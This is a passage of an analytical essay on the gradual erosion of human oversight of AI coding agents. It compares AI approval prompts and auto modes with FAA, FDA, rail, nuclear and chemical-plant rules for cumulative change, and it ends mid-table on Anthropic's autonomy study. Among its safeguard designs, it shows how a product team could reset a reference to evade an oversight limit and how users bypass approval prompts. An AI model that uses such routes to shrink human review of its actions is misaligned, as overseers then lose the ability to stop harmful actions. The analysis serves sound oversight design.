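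Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the change. It says that auto mode makes its newest models more practical for tasks lasting hours, and that team and enterprise customers who adopted it produced about 25 percent more pull requests. Early adopters may be more productive anyway, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference.

Both accounts could be partly true, because the first compares the new default with what users were doing in July 2026, and the second compares it with what they might have done if the prompts had been fewer and better chosen. On the evidence so far, auto mode probably protects the typical user better than the prompts did. There is much less evidence on whether the prompts had to become so ineffective. The following data would help settle that question.

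| Data | Result that would support "users had abandoned a weak check" | Result that would support "the design created the habit" |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rates for planted commands, by how many prompts a user has ever seen | Low from the first day | High at first, then falling as prompts accumulate |
| New users assigned at random to the usual prompts or to a few well-chosen ones | Similar catch rates and similar use of bypass mode | Users with fewer prompts catch more and bypass less |
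| The date of each user's first broad allow rule | Most users write one before seeing many prompts | Rules follow heavy prompting or a new "don't ask again" button |
| Settings and refusals of the users whom the August change moved | Most had broad rules or approved everything | Many had no such rules and were refusing harmful commands |

The random assignment would be the strongest test, because users who write broad rules may differ from other users in skill, patience or the value of their files. The test would also have to run for several months, because a habit that takes a year to form would not appear in a single session.

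Anthropic's staggered rollout allows an easier but weaker test. The default changed for individual and team plans on 14 August, while enterprise customers still had to opt in, so the company could compare how the rate of serious unrequested harm changed in each group over the following weeks. A larger fall among individual and team users would suggest that the new default made them safer. To learn whether it also removed an effective check for careful users, Anthropic would have to report separately on those who had written no broad rules and had regularly refused commands before the change.

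## Rules that compare each change with a fixed reference

Suppose the maker of an AI agent ships five releases in a year, and each one reduces by 20 percent the share of actions that a person checks before the agent takes them. The company could limit these reductions by comparing each release with either the previous one or the first version.

| Release | Review share left, first version = 100 | No more than 25% below the previous release | No more than 50% below the first version |
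|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | 64 | Passes | Passes |
| 3 | 51 | Passes | Passes |
| 4 | 41 | Passes | Stopped |
| 5 | 33 | Passes | Stopped |

The 50 percent limit stops the fourth release, although it sounds looser than the 25 percent limit. The 25 percent limit never stops a release, and after ten such releases the review share would be 11 percent of the original. Stopping the fourth release forces someone to decide whether to accept the total reduction. It doesn't prove that the release was a bad idea, since the company may have found something better than human review.

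Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and railways have all tried to write rules of this kind. The aviation rule has the longest record.

### Why the FAA began to add up small changes

Until the early 1940s, a US manufacturer that fitted a different engine to an aircraft had to apply for a new type certificate, the government's approval of a design. This was not a great burden, because safety standards changed little from year to year. Once the standards began to change quickly, the FAA's predecessor required a new certificate only for quite extensive design changes. Manufacturers could then amend an old certificate repeatedly, and the amended aircraft often had to meet only the standards that applied to the original.

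The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) describes how each model in a series might differ little from its predecessor, yet the last could differ considerably from the first. Some aircraft then in production had evolved from models certified 25 years earlier. They had features that addressed most of the newer standards, so the FAA did not call them unsafe, but nobody had to show that they met all of those standards. The FAA's remedy became known as the Changed Product Rule.

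The proposal drew more than 90 comments, over half of them about small aircraft and the companies that modify them. One commenter predicted that higher certification costs would stop manufacturers from changing existing designs, so safety improvements would stop too. The manufacturer Fairchild suspected that the real concern was unfair competition from old designs. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority worried instead that the FAA was moving towards accepting more change before requiring a new certificate.

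The FAA rejected the prediction that improvements would stop but accepted part of the argument behind it. It said that forcing unaffected parts of an aircraft to meet new standards could be unreasonably costly and might even reduce safety, because redesigning a proven part can introduce new problems. It also reversed the burden of proof for most aircraft, so that the applicant had to show why the latest standards should not apply, whereas previously the FAA had to show that the old standards were inadequate for a change.

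### How the Changed Product Rule treats a series of changes

The rule sorts major changes into three classes.

| Class | Test | Standards the manufacturer must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Not significant | The general configuration, principles of construction and assumptions used for certification all still hold | May use earlier standards, but none older than those on the existing certificate |
| Significant | At least one of them no longer holds | The latest standards for the change and the areas it affects, with some exceptions |
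| Substantial | The change is so extensive that the manufacturer must demonstrate nearly everything again | The latest standards for the whole aircraft, under a new type certificate |

A manufacturer making a significant change can still avoid a new standard if meeting it would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety.

Earlier changes count when the FAA decides whether a new one is significant. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft whose manufacturer adds a row of seats and raises the maximum takeoff weight by 9 percent. The manufacturer then updates the cockpit displays, and later raises the weight by another 10 percent. Neither of the first two changes brought the structure up to newer standards, so the FAA must consider a 19 percent increase over the original aircraft. The traditional threshold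 for a significant change is 10 percent. The count restarts for a part of the aircraft once the manufacturer shows that the part meets the latest standards.

In 2012 the FAA narrowed the wording of the rule. Taken literally, the 2000 version required applicants to show that the entire "changed product" met the applicable standards, which they had never done in practice. The new wording covered only the change and the areas it affected. Canada's regulator feared that manufacturers would now have each change judged on its own. In *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), the FAA replied that it would still consider all previous relevant changes when deciding whether a new one was significant. It said the amendment only clarified how much of the aircraft the applicant then had to show was compliant, and that Canada had confused the two questions.

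This answer is correct but incomplete. A rule can add up changes properly and still require a review of too little of the aircraft afterwards, which is part of what happened with the 737 MAX.

### Why the rule fell short on the 737 MAX

The FAA treated the MAX as a significant change to the 737, so newer standards applied to much of what Boeing had altered. However, the rule did not cover the unchanged sensors that MCAS relied on, and the FAA used the exception for impractical requirements to let Boeing keep an older crew alert design.

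The rule also measured the wrong thing for this purpose. It determined which edition of the safety standards applied to each part of the aircraft, but it did not measure how far a function could move a control surface or how quickly a pilot would have to stop it. An aircraft can formally meet a recent standard because its manufacturer assumes that pilots will react within four seconds.

MCAS gained most of its authority between drafts of a single design. The FAA had never certified a version limited to 0.6 degrees, so no such version could serve as a reference. Comparing the finished MAX with the previous 737 should still have revealed a powerful new function. But that comparison required an accurate description of the finished MAX, and Boeing's safety assessment described the weaker draft.

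The test for a substantial change was the strictest part of a rule against accumulated change, but it had another weakness. According to the committee's report to the FAA, applicants had long compared each change with the model they were modifying, as they did when judging significance, so the test had used a moving baseline for decades. The FAA's guidance on the point was unclear or contradictory.

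### The reference type design

Congress ordered a review of the rule after the MAX crashes, and a working group of international aviation authorities recommended a separate reference for the substantial test. In April 2024 the FAA set up a committee, made up mainly of manufacturers and trade associations, to work out the details. Its proposals distinguish two terms:

- The **baseline product** is the specific approved configuration that the applicant wants to change. It is the starting point for deciding whether a change is significant.
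- The **reference type design** is a configuration for which the manufacturer has shown that the whole product meets a set of standards acceptable to the FAA. It is the comparison for deciding whether the aircraft needs a new certificate.

For example, a manufacturer might certify an original model and then develop four successors in turn. The fourth successor's baseline product would be the third, but its reference type design would still be the original, unless the manufacturer had shown that a later model complied as a whole.

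The committee was "generally not in favor" of separating the two. It warned that a single old reference could become an economic barrier to developing new models, and it wanted to let manufacturers add newer references to the same certificate. The international authorities accepted this only if the whole aircraft met every current standard. In 2024 the committee asked that some older standards be allowed where the design achieved the safety objectives of the newer ones.

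The two sides moved closer in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), which the committee submitted on 8 July. A new reference would have to meet a single edition of the standards, the one in force when the manufacturer first applied. In one of the committee's examples, a manufacturer applies in February 2023 and the project falls two years behind. The changed parts must meet the standards of February 2025 unless an exception applies, but the reference stays at the 2023 edition. The manufacturer is therefore protected from changes to the reference's standards during the project, but must still prove compliance for the whole aircraft.

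How much change should trigger a new certificate is a harder question. The committee argued against a single number because the same percentage can mean very different things. A light aircraft fitted with a turbocharger can have over 100 percent more thrust at altitude with little else altered. It proposed that an airliner should need a new certificate if it met at least three of five criteria:

1. The main physical configuration or overall construction changes, for example from metal to composite.
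2. The airframe changes greatly, for example by more than 40 percent in fuselage length or 30 percent in wing area.
3. Accumulated system changes extensively affect the aircraft's architecture or critical aspects of how the crew works with it.
4. The engines use a different principle of propulsion.
5. Thrust or maximum takeoff weight changes by more than 45 percent.

The committee tried the criteria on past projects and found that a few aircraft approved under amended certificates might have needed new ones. But the criteria could still allow large changes without a new certificate. In one of the committee's examples, the aircraft has 109 percent more thrust than its reference, 66 percent more weight, a 41 percent longer fuselage and 40 percent more wing area. It has also gained a digital autopilot, an autothrottle, electronic displays, computer-controlled engines and new flight control functions.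 The committee judged the system changes to be "evolutionary", so the aircraft meets only the second and fifth criteria and keeps its old certificate.

The committee does not name this aircraft, but the figures closely match a comparison of the 737 MAX 8 with the first 737 of the 1960s. If it is the MAX, the proposed test would not have required a new certificate for it, even with a fixed reference. A series of modest system changes could still pass the test because nobody regards any of them as a change of architecture.

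The 2024 proposal also made generous exceptions for safety improvements, aircraft for special uses, applications in the first five years and any other change the FAA found acceptable. An aircraft already past the limit could grow by another 10 percent in each of several measurements. Most of these exceptions have reasonable grounds, particularly the one for safety improvements. But the exception for any other change the FAA found acceptable would let the agency waive the rule case by case, much as NASA waived its launch constraint before each shuttle flight.

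Other recommendations address the sensor problem more directly. Manufacturers would use their safety documents to trace a change from the functions it affects to the possible failures, and then to the systems that depend on one another. But Brian Richardet of Textron Aviation pointed out in his 2024 ballot that most products did not have proper versions of these documents until 2012 or later, so the method would be hardest to apply to old designs with long histories of change.

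Of the committee's 23 voting members, 16 agreed to the July 2026 addendum as written, six agreed with comments or exceptions, and one ballot was missing. The new reference is still a recommendation. The committee's text begins "If the FAA proceeds", and the existing rule applies until the FAA changes it.

### Medical devices and the last cleared version

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most medium-risk medical devices through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market.

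A manufacturer that changes a device the FDA has cleared must decide whether the change needs a new clearance. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device*, it should compare the changed device with the version the FDA last cleared and consider the cumulative effect of every change since then. If the manufacturer decides that it does not need a new clearance, it records its reasons and does not have to ask the FDA first. Once the FDA clears a new version, that version becomes the reference for later changes.

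A new device can also use a predicate that the FDA cleared by comparison with an older one, so the chain can grow very long. The best-known example is DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant with a metal ball that moves inside a metal cup. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its predicates in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013 and found 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the implant without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after British data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

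The comparison allowed DePuy to rely on similarity to earlier products when there was little direct evidence about this implant. The chain did not cause the implant to fail, though, and many devices with long chains work well. A short clinical trial might also have missed a problem that took years to appear. In 2016 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal total hip replacements to apply for full premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

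Clearing each new version separately would be slow for software that its maker retrains every few months. In 2022 Congress authorised the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but a change outside the plan may need one. For example, a plan for software that looks for tumours could allow retraining as long as the new version finds at least 90 percent of the tumours in a fixed set of scans.

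The 2022 law also limits how far the reference can move. When a company seeks clearance for a later device, it can use as a predicate only the version that existed before any changes under the plan, even if the manufacturer has since improved its software ten times.

### Railways and the sum of minor changes

EU Regulation 402/2013 requires a company proposing a railway change that affects safety to decide, using expert judgement, whether the change is significant. The criteria are the consequences of failure, novelty, complexity, how easily the company can monitor the change, whether the change can be reversed, and "additionality". For additionality, the company takes into account all recent safety-related changes that it did not judge significant. A significant change must go through a formal risk assessment that an independent body checks.

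Additionality addresses gradual erosion more directly than anything in the FAA's rule, because it requires the company to re-examine changes that escaped full review. A railway could not defend its fourth cut in signal maintenance just by saying that the cut was small. However, the regulation does not define "recent". When Alaska Airlines last lengthened its greasing interval in 1996, a planner might well have considered the 1985 decision too old to count. The company also makes the first judgement, so the independent body may never see a series of changes that the company considers minor.

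### Europe's study of one pilot in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly a large airliner during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea, and of a possible later step in which one pilot would fly the whole trip. Both had to be at least as safe as today's two-pilot operations, so the first step could not serve as the reference for the second.

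The choice of reference mattered because airlines already let a pilot nap briefly at the controls. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) says these naps last no more than 45 minutes, while the proposed periods with one pilot would last 120 to 150 minutes. A regulator who started from the nap could have seen the proposal as an extension of an existing practice. Comparing the proposal with two alert pilots shows that it removes a colleague who can cross-check decisions and notice if the other pilot falls ill.

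The researchers surveyed pilots, reviewed earlier studies and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. When a problem ended the rest period early, crews reported trouble working as a team again, partly because one pilot had just woken up. Most participants in one set of experiments also struggled to follow the rule that a pilot should recover fully from sleep before helping. The researchers did not find that grogginess worsened the crews' performance, but one of the experiments had few participants. Earlier research suggested that grogginess could last up to 35 minutes.

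The manufacturers had promised new systems to support the lone pilot. Rutten and colleagues report that the manufacturers gave no details of the systems meant to help crews hand over, so nobody could estimate how well they would work. EASA concluded that equivalence with two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. It directed its rulemaking towards trying new cockpit technology with two pilots on board, and said any later step would depend on the results.

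The study halted the proposal because its supporters could not show that flying with one pilot in the cruise was equally safe. It did not prove that the practice is more dangerous. Under a rule that required EASA to prove harm, the missing information about the new systems would have helped the manufacturers.

Two-pilot operation resulted from earlier crew reductions. The FAA committee's 2024 report includes two airliners whose manufacturers cut the crew from three to two, and it classes neither change as substantial. Two-pilot crews have a long safety record, so EASA did not need to compare one pilot with the five-person crews of the early 1950s. But a regulator that uses today's practice as its reference accepts every earlier reduction as settled. If it approved one pilot for the cruise and then used that as the reference for the next proposal, it would again be using a moving baseline.

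### Choosing the reference and the limit

The rules differ most in what they compare and in who has to make the case for a change.

| Rule | Reference | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, significant changes | The last time the affected area met the latest standards | For most aircraft, the applicant must justify using older standards |
| FAA, proposed test for substantial changes | A whole design that met one edition of the standards | The FAA must find that the difference is extensive enough |
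| FDA, changes to a cleared device | The version the FDA last cleared | The manufacturer decides whether to ask for a new clearance |
| EU railways | The system before recent changes that the company did not judge significant | The company decides whether the change is significant |
| EASA, fewer pilots | Today's two-pilot operations | Those proposing the change must show equal safety |

The first version of an AI agent can be a poor reference, even though it is the obvious choice. If it required approval so often that users clicked through everything, a rule that protected its review share would preserve a check that caught little. The company could instead use the earliest version whose human oversight it had tested and found acceptable. If it has never tested any version, it can still measure change from the first one, but it cannot claim that version was safe.

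Any reference becomes outdated eventually, so someone needs the power to replace it. If the team shipping the releases has that power, it can easily get around the limit. In the five-release example, the review share was 51 percent of the original after the third release. If the team reset the reference at that point, the fourth and fifth releases would pass. By resetting after every third release, it could ship nine without breaking the 50 percent limit and end up with 13 percent of the original review share. The proposed aviation rule guards against this better, because a manufacturer has to show that the whole aircraft complies before the FAA accepts a new reference. An AI company could likewise require a test of the complete agent and approval from someone outside the product team. It could also keep publishing the comparison with the original reference after a reset.

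The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of reference. In the earlier example of three teams that together removed 71 percent of the oversight, all three changes would have passed a 50 percent limit on each factor, so the company would have needed another limit on the combined chance of stopping a harmful action. The FAA committee's three-of-five test has a similar weakness, because an aircraft can change enormously in two respects without reaching the limit. A company can reduce this risk by setting a separate limit for any measure where a large change could be disastrous on its own, such as the largest payment an agent can make without approval.

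Once a release exceeds the limit, the company needs to assign someone to show that the loss is acceptable. It makes sense to choose the team that wants the change, since that team knows most about it and can run the tests. The team might show, for example, that an automated reviewer stops more of the planted harmful actions than people did with the reference version. But this requirement is easy to meet if the reference is weak, as it may have been when Anthropic compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts.

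## Periodic reviews, expiring exceptions and the authority to reverse

A rule that compares a change with a fixed reference usually requires someone to judge whether the change is large enough to matter. Some safeguards avoid that judgement. Reviews can be scheduled for set dates, permissions can expire unless someone renews them, and an office outside the team that wants a change can have the power to refuse it.

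### Ten-yearly reviews of nuclear plants

Nuclear plant operators replace equipment, rewrite procedures and reorganise staff throughout a plant's life, and review each modification as it happens. Many countries also require them to review the whole plant about every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is revising its 2013 guide to these reviews. The draft, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, gives ten reasons for the interval. One is that a decade of modifications may together reduce safety or make the safety documents harder to use. Others include ageing, new standards and changes in staffing. If the gap were longer, the plant could also lose the people who remember the previous review.

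The review has four main steps:

1. The operator and the regulator agree on the scope, the standards to apply and a cut-off date for the evidence.
2. Teams examine 14 "safety factors", such as the plant's design, the actual condition of its equipment, and its organisation. They compare the plant with current standards and reassess any exemptions it has received.
3. The operator combines the findings, because weaknesses that are tolerable separately may be dangerous together.
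4. The operator approves a schedule of repairs and improvements, and the regulator reviews both the findings and the schedule.

The operator alone is responsible for carrying out the review. The regulator decides whether the basis for the plant's licence is still valid and can take action if it isn't. This matters most in countries like France, where, according to Austria's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), operating licences have no end date.

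Sizewell B is Britain's only operating pressurised water reactor. Its operator, EDF, began the plant's third such review in 2021 and submitted it in January 2024. EDF concluded that the plant could run safely until 2035 and listed 42 significant issues and 295 minor ones to resolve. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) then carried out 15 assessments of EDF's work. According to ONR's *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review (PSR3)* (2025), 12 found the review adequate and three did not.

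The plant had not changed dramatically since the previous review, but the standards and EDF's organisation had. EDF argued that its analysis of possible faults, written about thirty years earlier for the plant's opening, was still essentially sound, and that earlier reviews had considered the standards of their day. ONR's inspector found too little evidence that this review had considered modern standards. EDF had in effect brought a moving baseline into a procedure designed to avoid one. It had also not checked closely enough whether earlier analysts' reasons for ruling out some hazards still held.

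Some significant problems from the previous review were also still open ten years after ONR's decision on it, although ONR normally expects operators to fix such problems within two years. ONR told EDF to redo two of its reports, sent an enforcement letter and listed 16 findings that needed further work. It let the plant keep running because its inspectors saw no immediate danger, but it would not endorse EDF's claim about the next ten years until it had seen the new reports. The review exposed a large backlog, but having a review date had not been enough to get EDF to clear it.

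The United States does not require ten-yearly reviews. NRC's *Periodic Safety Review* explains that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered a similar idea in the early 1990s but decided that its existing programmes gave enough protection. These include keeping two or three resident inspectors at each plant and having the operator update the basis for its licence every two years. The IAEA accepts continuous programmes like this if they are as thorough as a periodic review. A resident inspector may spot a fault within days that a ten-yearly review would find years later. However, inspectors mostly check a plant against the rules that already apply to it. Unless a new requirement is necessary for adequate protection or compliance, the NRC must show that its safety benefit would be substantial and would justify the cost. Old assumptions may therefore last longer under the American system.

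### Five-yearly hazard analyses at chemical plants

US companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals must analyse what could go wrong in each process. Under the rule quoted by the consultancy Primatech, a team must update and "revalidate" the analysis at least every five years so that it matches the current process. The team must include someone who knows the method of analysis and someone who knows that process. The company does not need a regulator's approval for the result, but it must act on the findings. A parallel Environmental Protection Agency rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis*, requires a written schedule and a record of how the company resolved each recommendation.

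Bridges, Tew and Massello (2018), in *Best Practices for PHA Revalidations*, say the team should examine the previous analysis, its recommendations, and every change and incident since. They explain that changes can combine to create a hazard that was not possible when the company reviewed each one. The team should also look for changes that nobody submitted for review. A revalidation takes roughly two thirds as long as the original analysis, or about a tenth as long if the company has updated the analysis after every change.

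Williams corrected only half of a dangerous change at its chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana. The plant had two reboilers, vessels that heat liquid, and one was a spare. Williams had installed valves that could cut off either reboiler from its pressure-relief device. *Why the Williams Olefins Geismar Plant Explosion Happened*, by the personal injury law firm Arnold & Itkin, says that in 2006 and 2008 people inside and outside the company recommended sealing the valves open. In 2010 the company did this for the reboiler in use but not for the spare. A hazard analysis the next year wrongly recorded that both were safe.

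In June 2013 the spare reboiler burst after heating up with the valves closed. The explosion and fire killed two workers, and 167 people reported injuries, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation, *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016). The board found that Williams had not effectively reviewed the installation of the valves.

The 2011 team could have found the mistake by looking at the spare reboiler. A team that works mainly from the previous analysis can easily repeat its errors. *The Most Effective Approach to Updating PHAs* (2020) warns that revalidation can become "a mind-numbing exercise in blind agreement", partly because managers expect it to be much quicker than the original. It recommends that companies sometimes start again and use the old analysis only for reference. At Geismar, the CSB recommended that an expert from outside the site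 lead an assessment of its safety programmes at least every three years.

### Exceptions that expire

Process plants sometimes have to switch off a safety device for maintenance. For example, a refinery might disable the automatic shutdown that stops a tank from overfilling so that a technician can replace a sensor. A bypass register records which device is off, why, who approved it, what protects the tank in the meantime, and when the device must be working again. The supervisor on the next shift reads the register before taking over. The US chemical safety rule requires companies to consider how long any temporary change needs to last.

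When an exception has an expiry date, someone has to justify keeping it, rather than remember to restore the old setting. For example, Citigroup loosened a price limit in March 2020. If that change had expired every 90 days, someone would have had to renew it eight times before the mistaken trade of May 2022.

Renewals can become automatic, though, as NASA's waivers did before Challenger. A seven-day bypass that managers renew 20 times lasts almost five months, even though each approval covers only seven days. A company can counter this by recording the bypass's original start date in a register and requiring a more senior manager to approve each renewal. The register should also group disabled devices by the equipment they protect, because switching off either the tank's automatic shutdown or its alarm may be acceptable while the other works, but switching off both could be disastrous.

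### Permissions that outlive their purpose

Privilege creep is the gradual build-up of computer access that people no longer need. An employee who moves from payroll to sales may keep access to everyone's salary records. ADMIN Magazine's *Identity Governance regulates access control in Azure AD* notes that long-serving staff collect permissions they never give back. Each permission was probably reasonable when someone granted it, but an attacker who takes over the account gets them all.

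SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes regular reviews of people's privileges. Organisations that adopt this control choose the interval between reviews and remove privileges that are no longer necessary. In a typical review, a manager receives a list of staff and their permissions and marks each permission to keep or remove. The catalogue also includes a control for shutting off temporary accounts automatically.

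Managers who review access permissions seem to keep nearly all of them. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, asked ten experts what share of permissions in medium and large organisations was excessive, and the average estimate was 22.8 percent. They contrast this with a real case from Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*, in which reviewers removed 1.2 percent of permissions. If both figures applied to the same company, its reviewers would have removed at most about 5 percent of the excessive permissions. However, the experts were estimating, and the company in the case may have had fewer excessive permissions than most. The 1.2 percent is also a share of permissions, so it does not show how many managers approved their whole list.

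Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 102 university participants reviewed 160 permissions for an invented marketing department. Half of the permissions were excessive, and a one-page description of the department gave enough information to identify them. The researchers preselected "accept" for one group, "reject" for another and nothing for the third.

| Preselected answer | Average time | Permissions kept |
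|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 57.8% |
| Accept | 19 minutes | 58.7% |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 51.8% |

The right answer was to keep 50 percent of the permissions. Preselecting "reject" made people remove more permissions, including more that staff needed, so their decisions were no more accurate. One person accepted everything and another rejected everything, each following the preselected answer.

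Judging by their error rates, participants with no preselected answer removed about three quarters of the excessive permissions. This is far better than the real case suggests, probably because they had clear information and excessive permissions were common. They also had nothing to lose by removing one. In a real company, a manager who removes a permission by mistake soon hears from an angry colleague. If the manager keeps an excessive one, probably nobody will notice, and everyone who approved it before shares the blame. (Two of the four researchers worked for the company that sells the review software used in the experiment, but the modest results do not make much of an advertisement.)

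Companies can track the share of permissions that reviewers remove, but Schira acknowledges in *Rethinking User Access Certifications* (2018) that a very low share may mean either excellent controls or tired reviewers. Schira also suggests reviewing less often when reviewers make few changes. Under that rule, a manager who approves everything without reading would make the reviews look unnecessary. A company could guard against this by planting a few permissions that a careful manager would remove.

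Automation can remove much of the work. An access system linked to the personnel system can revoke an employee's old permissions the same day they change jobs. Schira argues that periodic reviews then add less value, and that managers should concentrate on the riskiest permissions.

### An office with the power to refuse

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had also come off on earlier flights, and NASA had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) looked for organisational causes as well as the physical one. It had expected to find a strong safety organisation, unlike the one that failed before the Challenger accident, but found overconfident managers who followed cumbersome rules at the expense of basic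 safety.

One reason was that the shuttle programme was responsible for its schedule but could also waive its own technical requirements. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins" (quoted by Warwick). The board did not trust renewed vigilance to keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years, so it proposed a permanent independent technical authority. Under the proposal, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, only this authority could grant waivers from technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, so the programme could not cut the authority's budget. The board also asked NASA to report to Congress every year on its progress.

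NASA put the authority in its Chief Engineer's office, outside the shuttle programme's chain of command. The group overseeing the shuttle's return to flight judged that this met the board's intent, according to a report published by SpaceRef. NASA also created an engineering and safety centre to run independent tests and analyses.

The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's Chief Engineer and head of safety both declined to approve the next shuttle launch because more foam might break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials stood by their objections but did not try to block the flight, and the shuttle returned safely.

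Independence made the disagreement visible and forced a named person to take responsibility for the risk, but it did not give the engineers the final say. NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after Columbia without losing another crew, but it had also redesigned the fuel tank and begun inspecting shuttles in orbit, so the record cannot show how much the authority contributed.

### Locks and time limits for coding agents

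In June 2026, the same month VS Code made Autopilot available to everyone, GitHub gave companies a way to stop their programmers from skipping approval prompts. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* describes a setting that an administrator adds to a file in the company's private repository. VS Code and Copilot's command-line tool then apply it to everyone licensed through the company's account. This moves the decision from the programmer, who wants to finish the task, to an administrator, who has less reason to hurry.

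The lock does nothing until an administrator turns it on, and it does not cover someone using a personal licence. A company would also need to control who can edit the file. Most importantly, people may still not read the prompts that the lock forces to appear. Given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers refused, a company might do better to forbid bypassing but allow a well-tested automated reviewer.

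Time limits can keep an agent from building up privileges. VS Code lets a user approve a tool for the current session only. If a programmer lets an agent delete files while clearing out an old project, and that permission ends with the session, the agent will have to ask again before deleting files from a live project a month later. But a programmer who has to renew the same harmless permission every morning will soon do it without thinking. A company could let harmless permissions last longer and reserve session limits for actions that are hard to undo. Removing rules that have not been used for 30 days would also help, though it would leave in place any broad rule that the agent uses daily, such as permission to run any Python code.

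### Cost and decay

| Mechanism | What triggers it | Main cost | How it becomes routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-yearly nuclear review | A date | Up to three years of work, plus the regulator's assessment | The operator relies on earlier reviews and leaves old problems open |
| Five-yearly hazard analysis | A date | About 10 to 66 percent of the time the original took | The team copies the previous analysis |
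| Expiring exception | A deadline for each exception | Renewals, and disruption if nobody renews | Managers renew without asking why |
| Access review | A date or a change of job | Managers' time, across 100,000 or more permissions in a large company | Managers keep everything |
| Independent authority | A request for a waiver or approval | Permanent expert staff and slower decisions | The experts adopt the programme's view, or its leaders overrule them |
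| Administrator's lock | An attempt to skip prompts | More interruptions | Administrators grant exceptions to anyone who complains |

An expiring permission guards against forgetfulness better than a periodic review does, because it ends if people neglect it, while a neglected review leaves the accumulated changes in place. But expiry is a poor choice where losing the permission could itself do harm. For instance, an agent that renews a hospital website's security certificates should not lose its permission over a holiday weekend. The hospital could instead send a warning well in advance and name someone who must decide whether to extend the permission.

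Reviews must also be frequent enough to catch changes while people can still reverse them. A ten-year interval may suit a reactor that changes slowly, but Claude Code's auto mode went from a new option to the default for many users in five months. An annual review, like trading firms' self-assessments, could easily have missed that whole period. Quarterly reviews would make more sense for an AI agent, with an earlier one if it reaches a set number of releases first. Each review should include a test of the complete agent, so that reviewers do not just confirm the previous findings.

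## Measuring how much autonomy AI agents have

A quarterly review of an AI agent should measure how much the agent does without a person and whether anyone could stop it in time, using measurements that reviewers can compare with those of earlier versions. Most tests instead measure what an agent is able to do alone. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, treat autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without outside guidance, which researchers can test by giving it tasks to do alone. But Feng and colleagues argued that how much of that capacity an agent may use is a separate decision. Researchers therefore also have to look at how people use agents in practice.

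### Anthropic's study of real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sources. The first is Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions because Anthropic makes the product. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other businesses use to build Claude into their own products. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the data and did not read the conversations themselves.

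Anthropic timed each "turn" in Claude Code, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. After mid-January it fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this was because the user base doubled, bringing in different kinds of work, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks.

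The study also measured how people supervised the agent.

| Measure | Starting figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9%, for more experienced users |
| Human interventions per session, among Anthropic's staff | 5.4, in August 2025 | 3.3, in December 2025 |

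Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in when necessary. This is plausible, but the first two rows compare users with different amounts of experience and do not show how any one person changed. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out must have averaged about five a day, so they were unusually heavy users who may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

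In the API sample, 80 percent of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent of calls. Only 0.8 percent seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. People seemed to be involved in 67 percent of calls for highly complex goals, compared with 87 percent for the simplest ones.

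The 73 percent figure could be too high or too low. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, it was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, which would inflate the figure. The figure could also be too low because a customer's staff may review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot observe.

### Why the same figure can be good or bad news

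Each of these measures can change for a reassuring reason or a worrying one.

| Change | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
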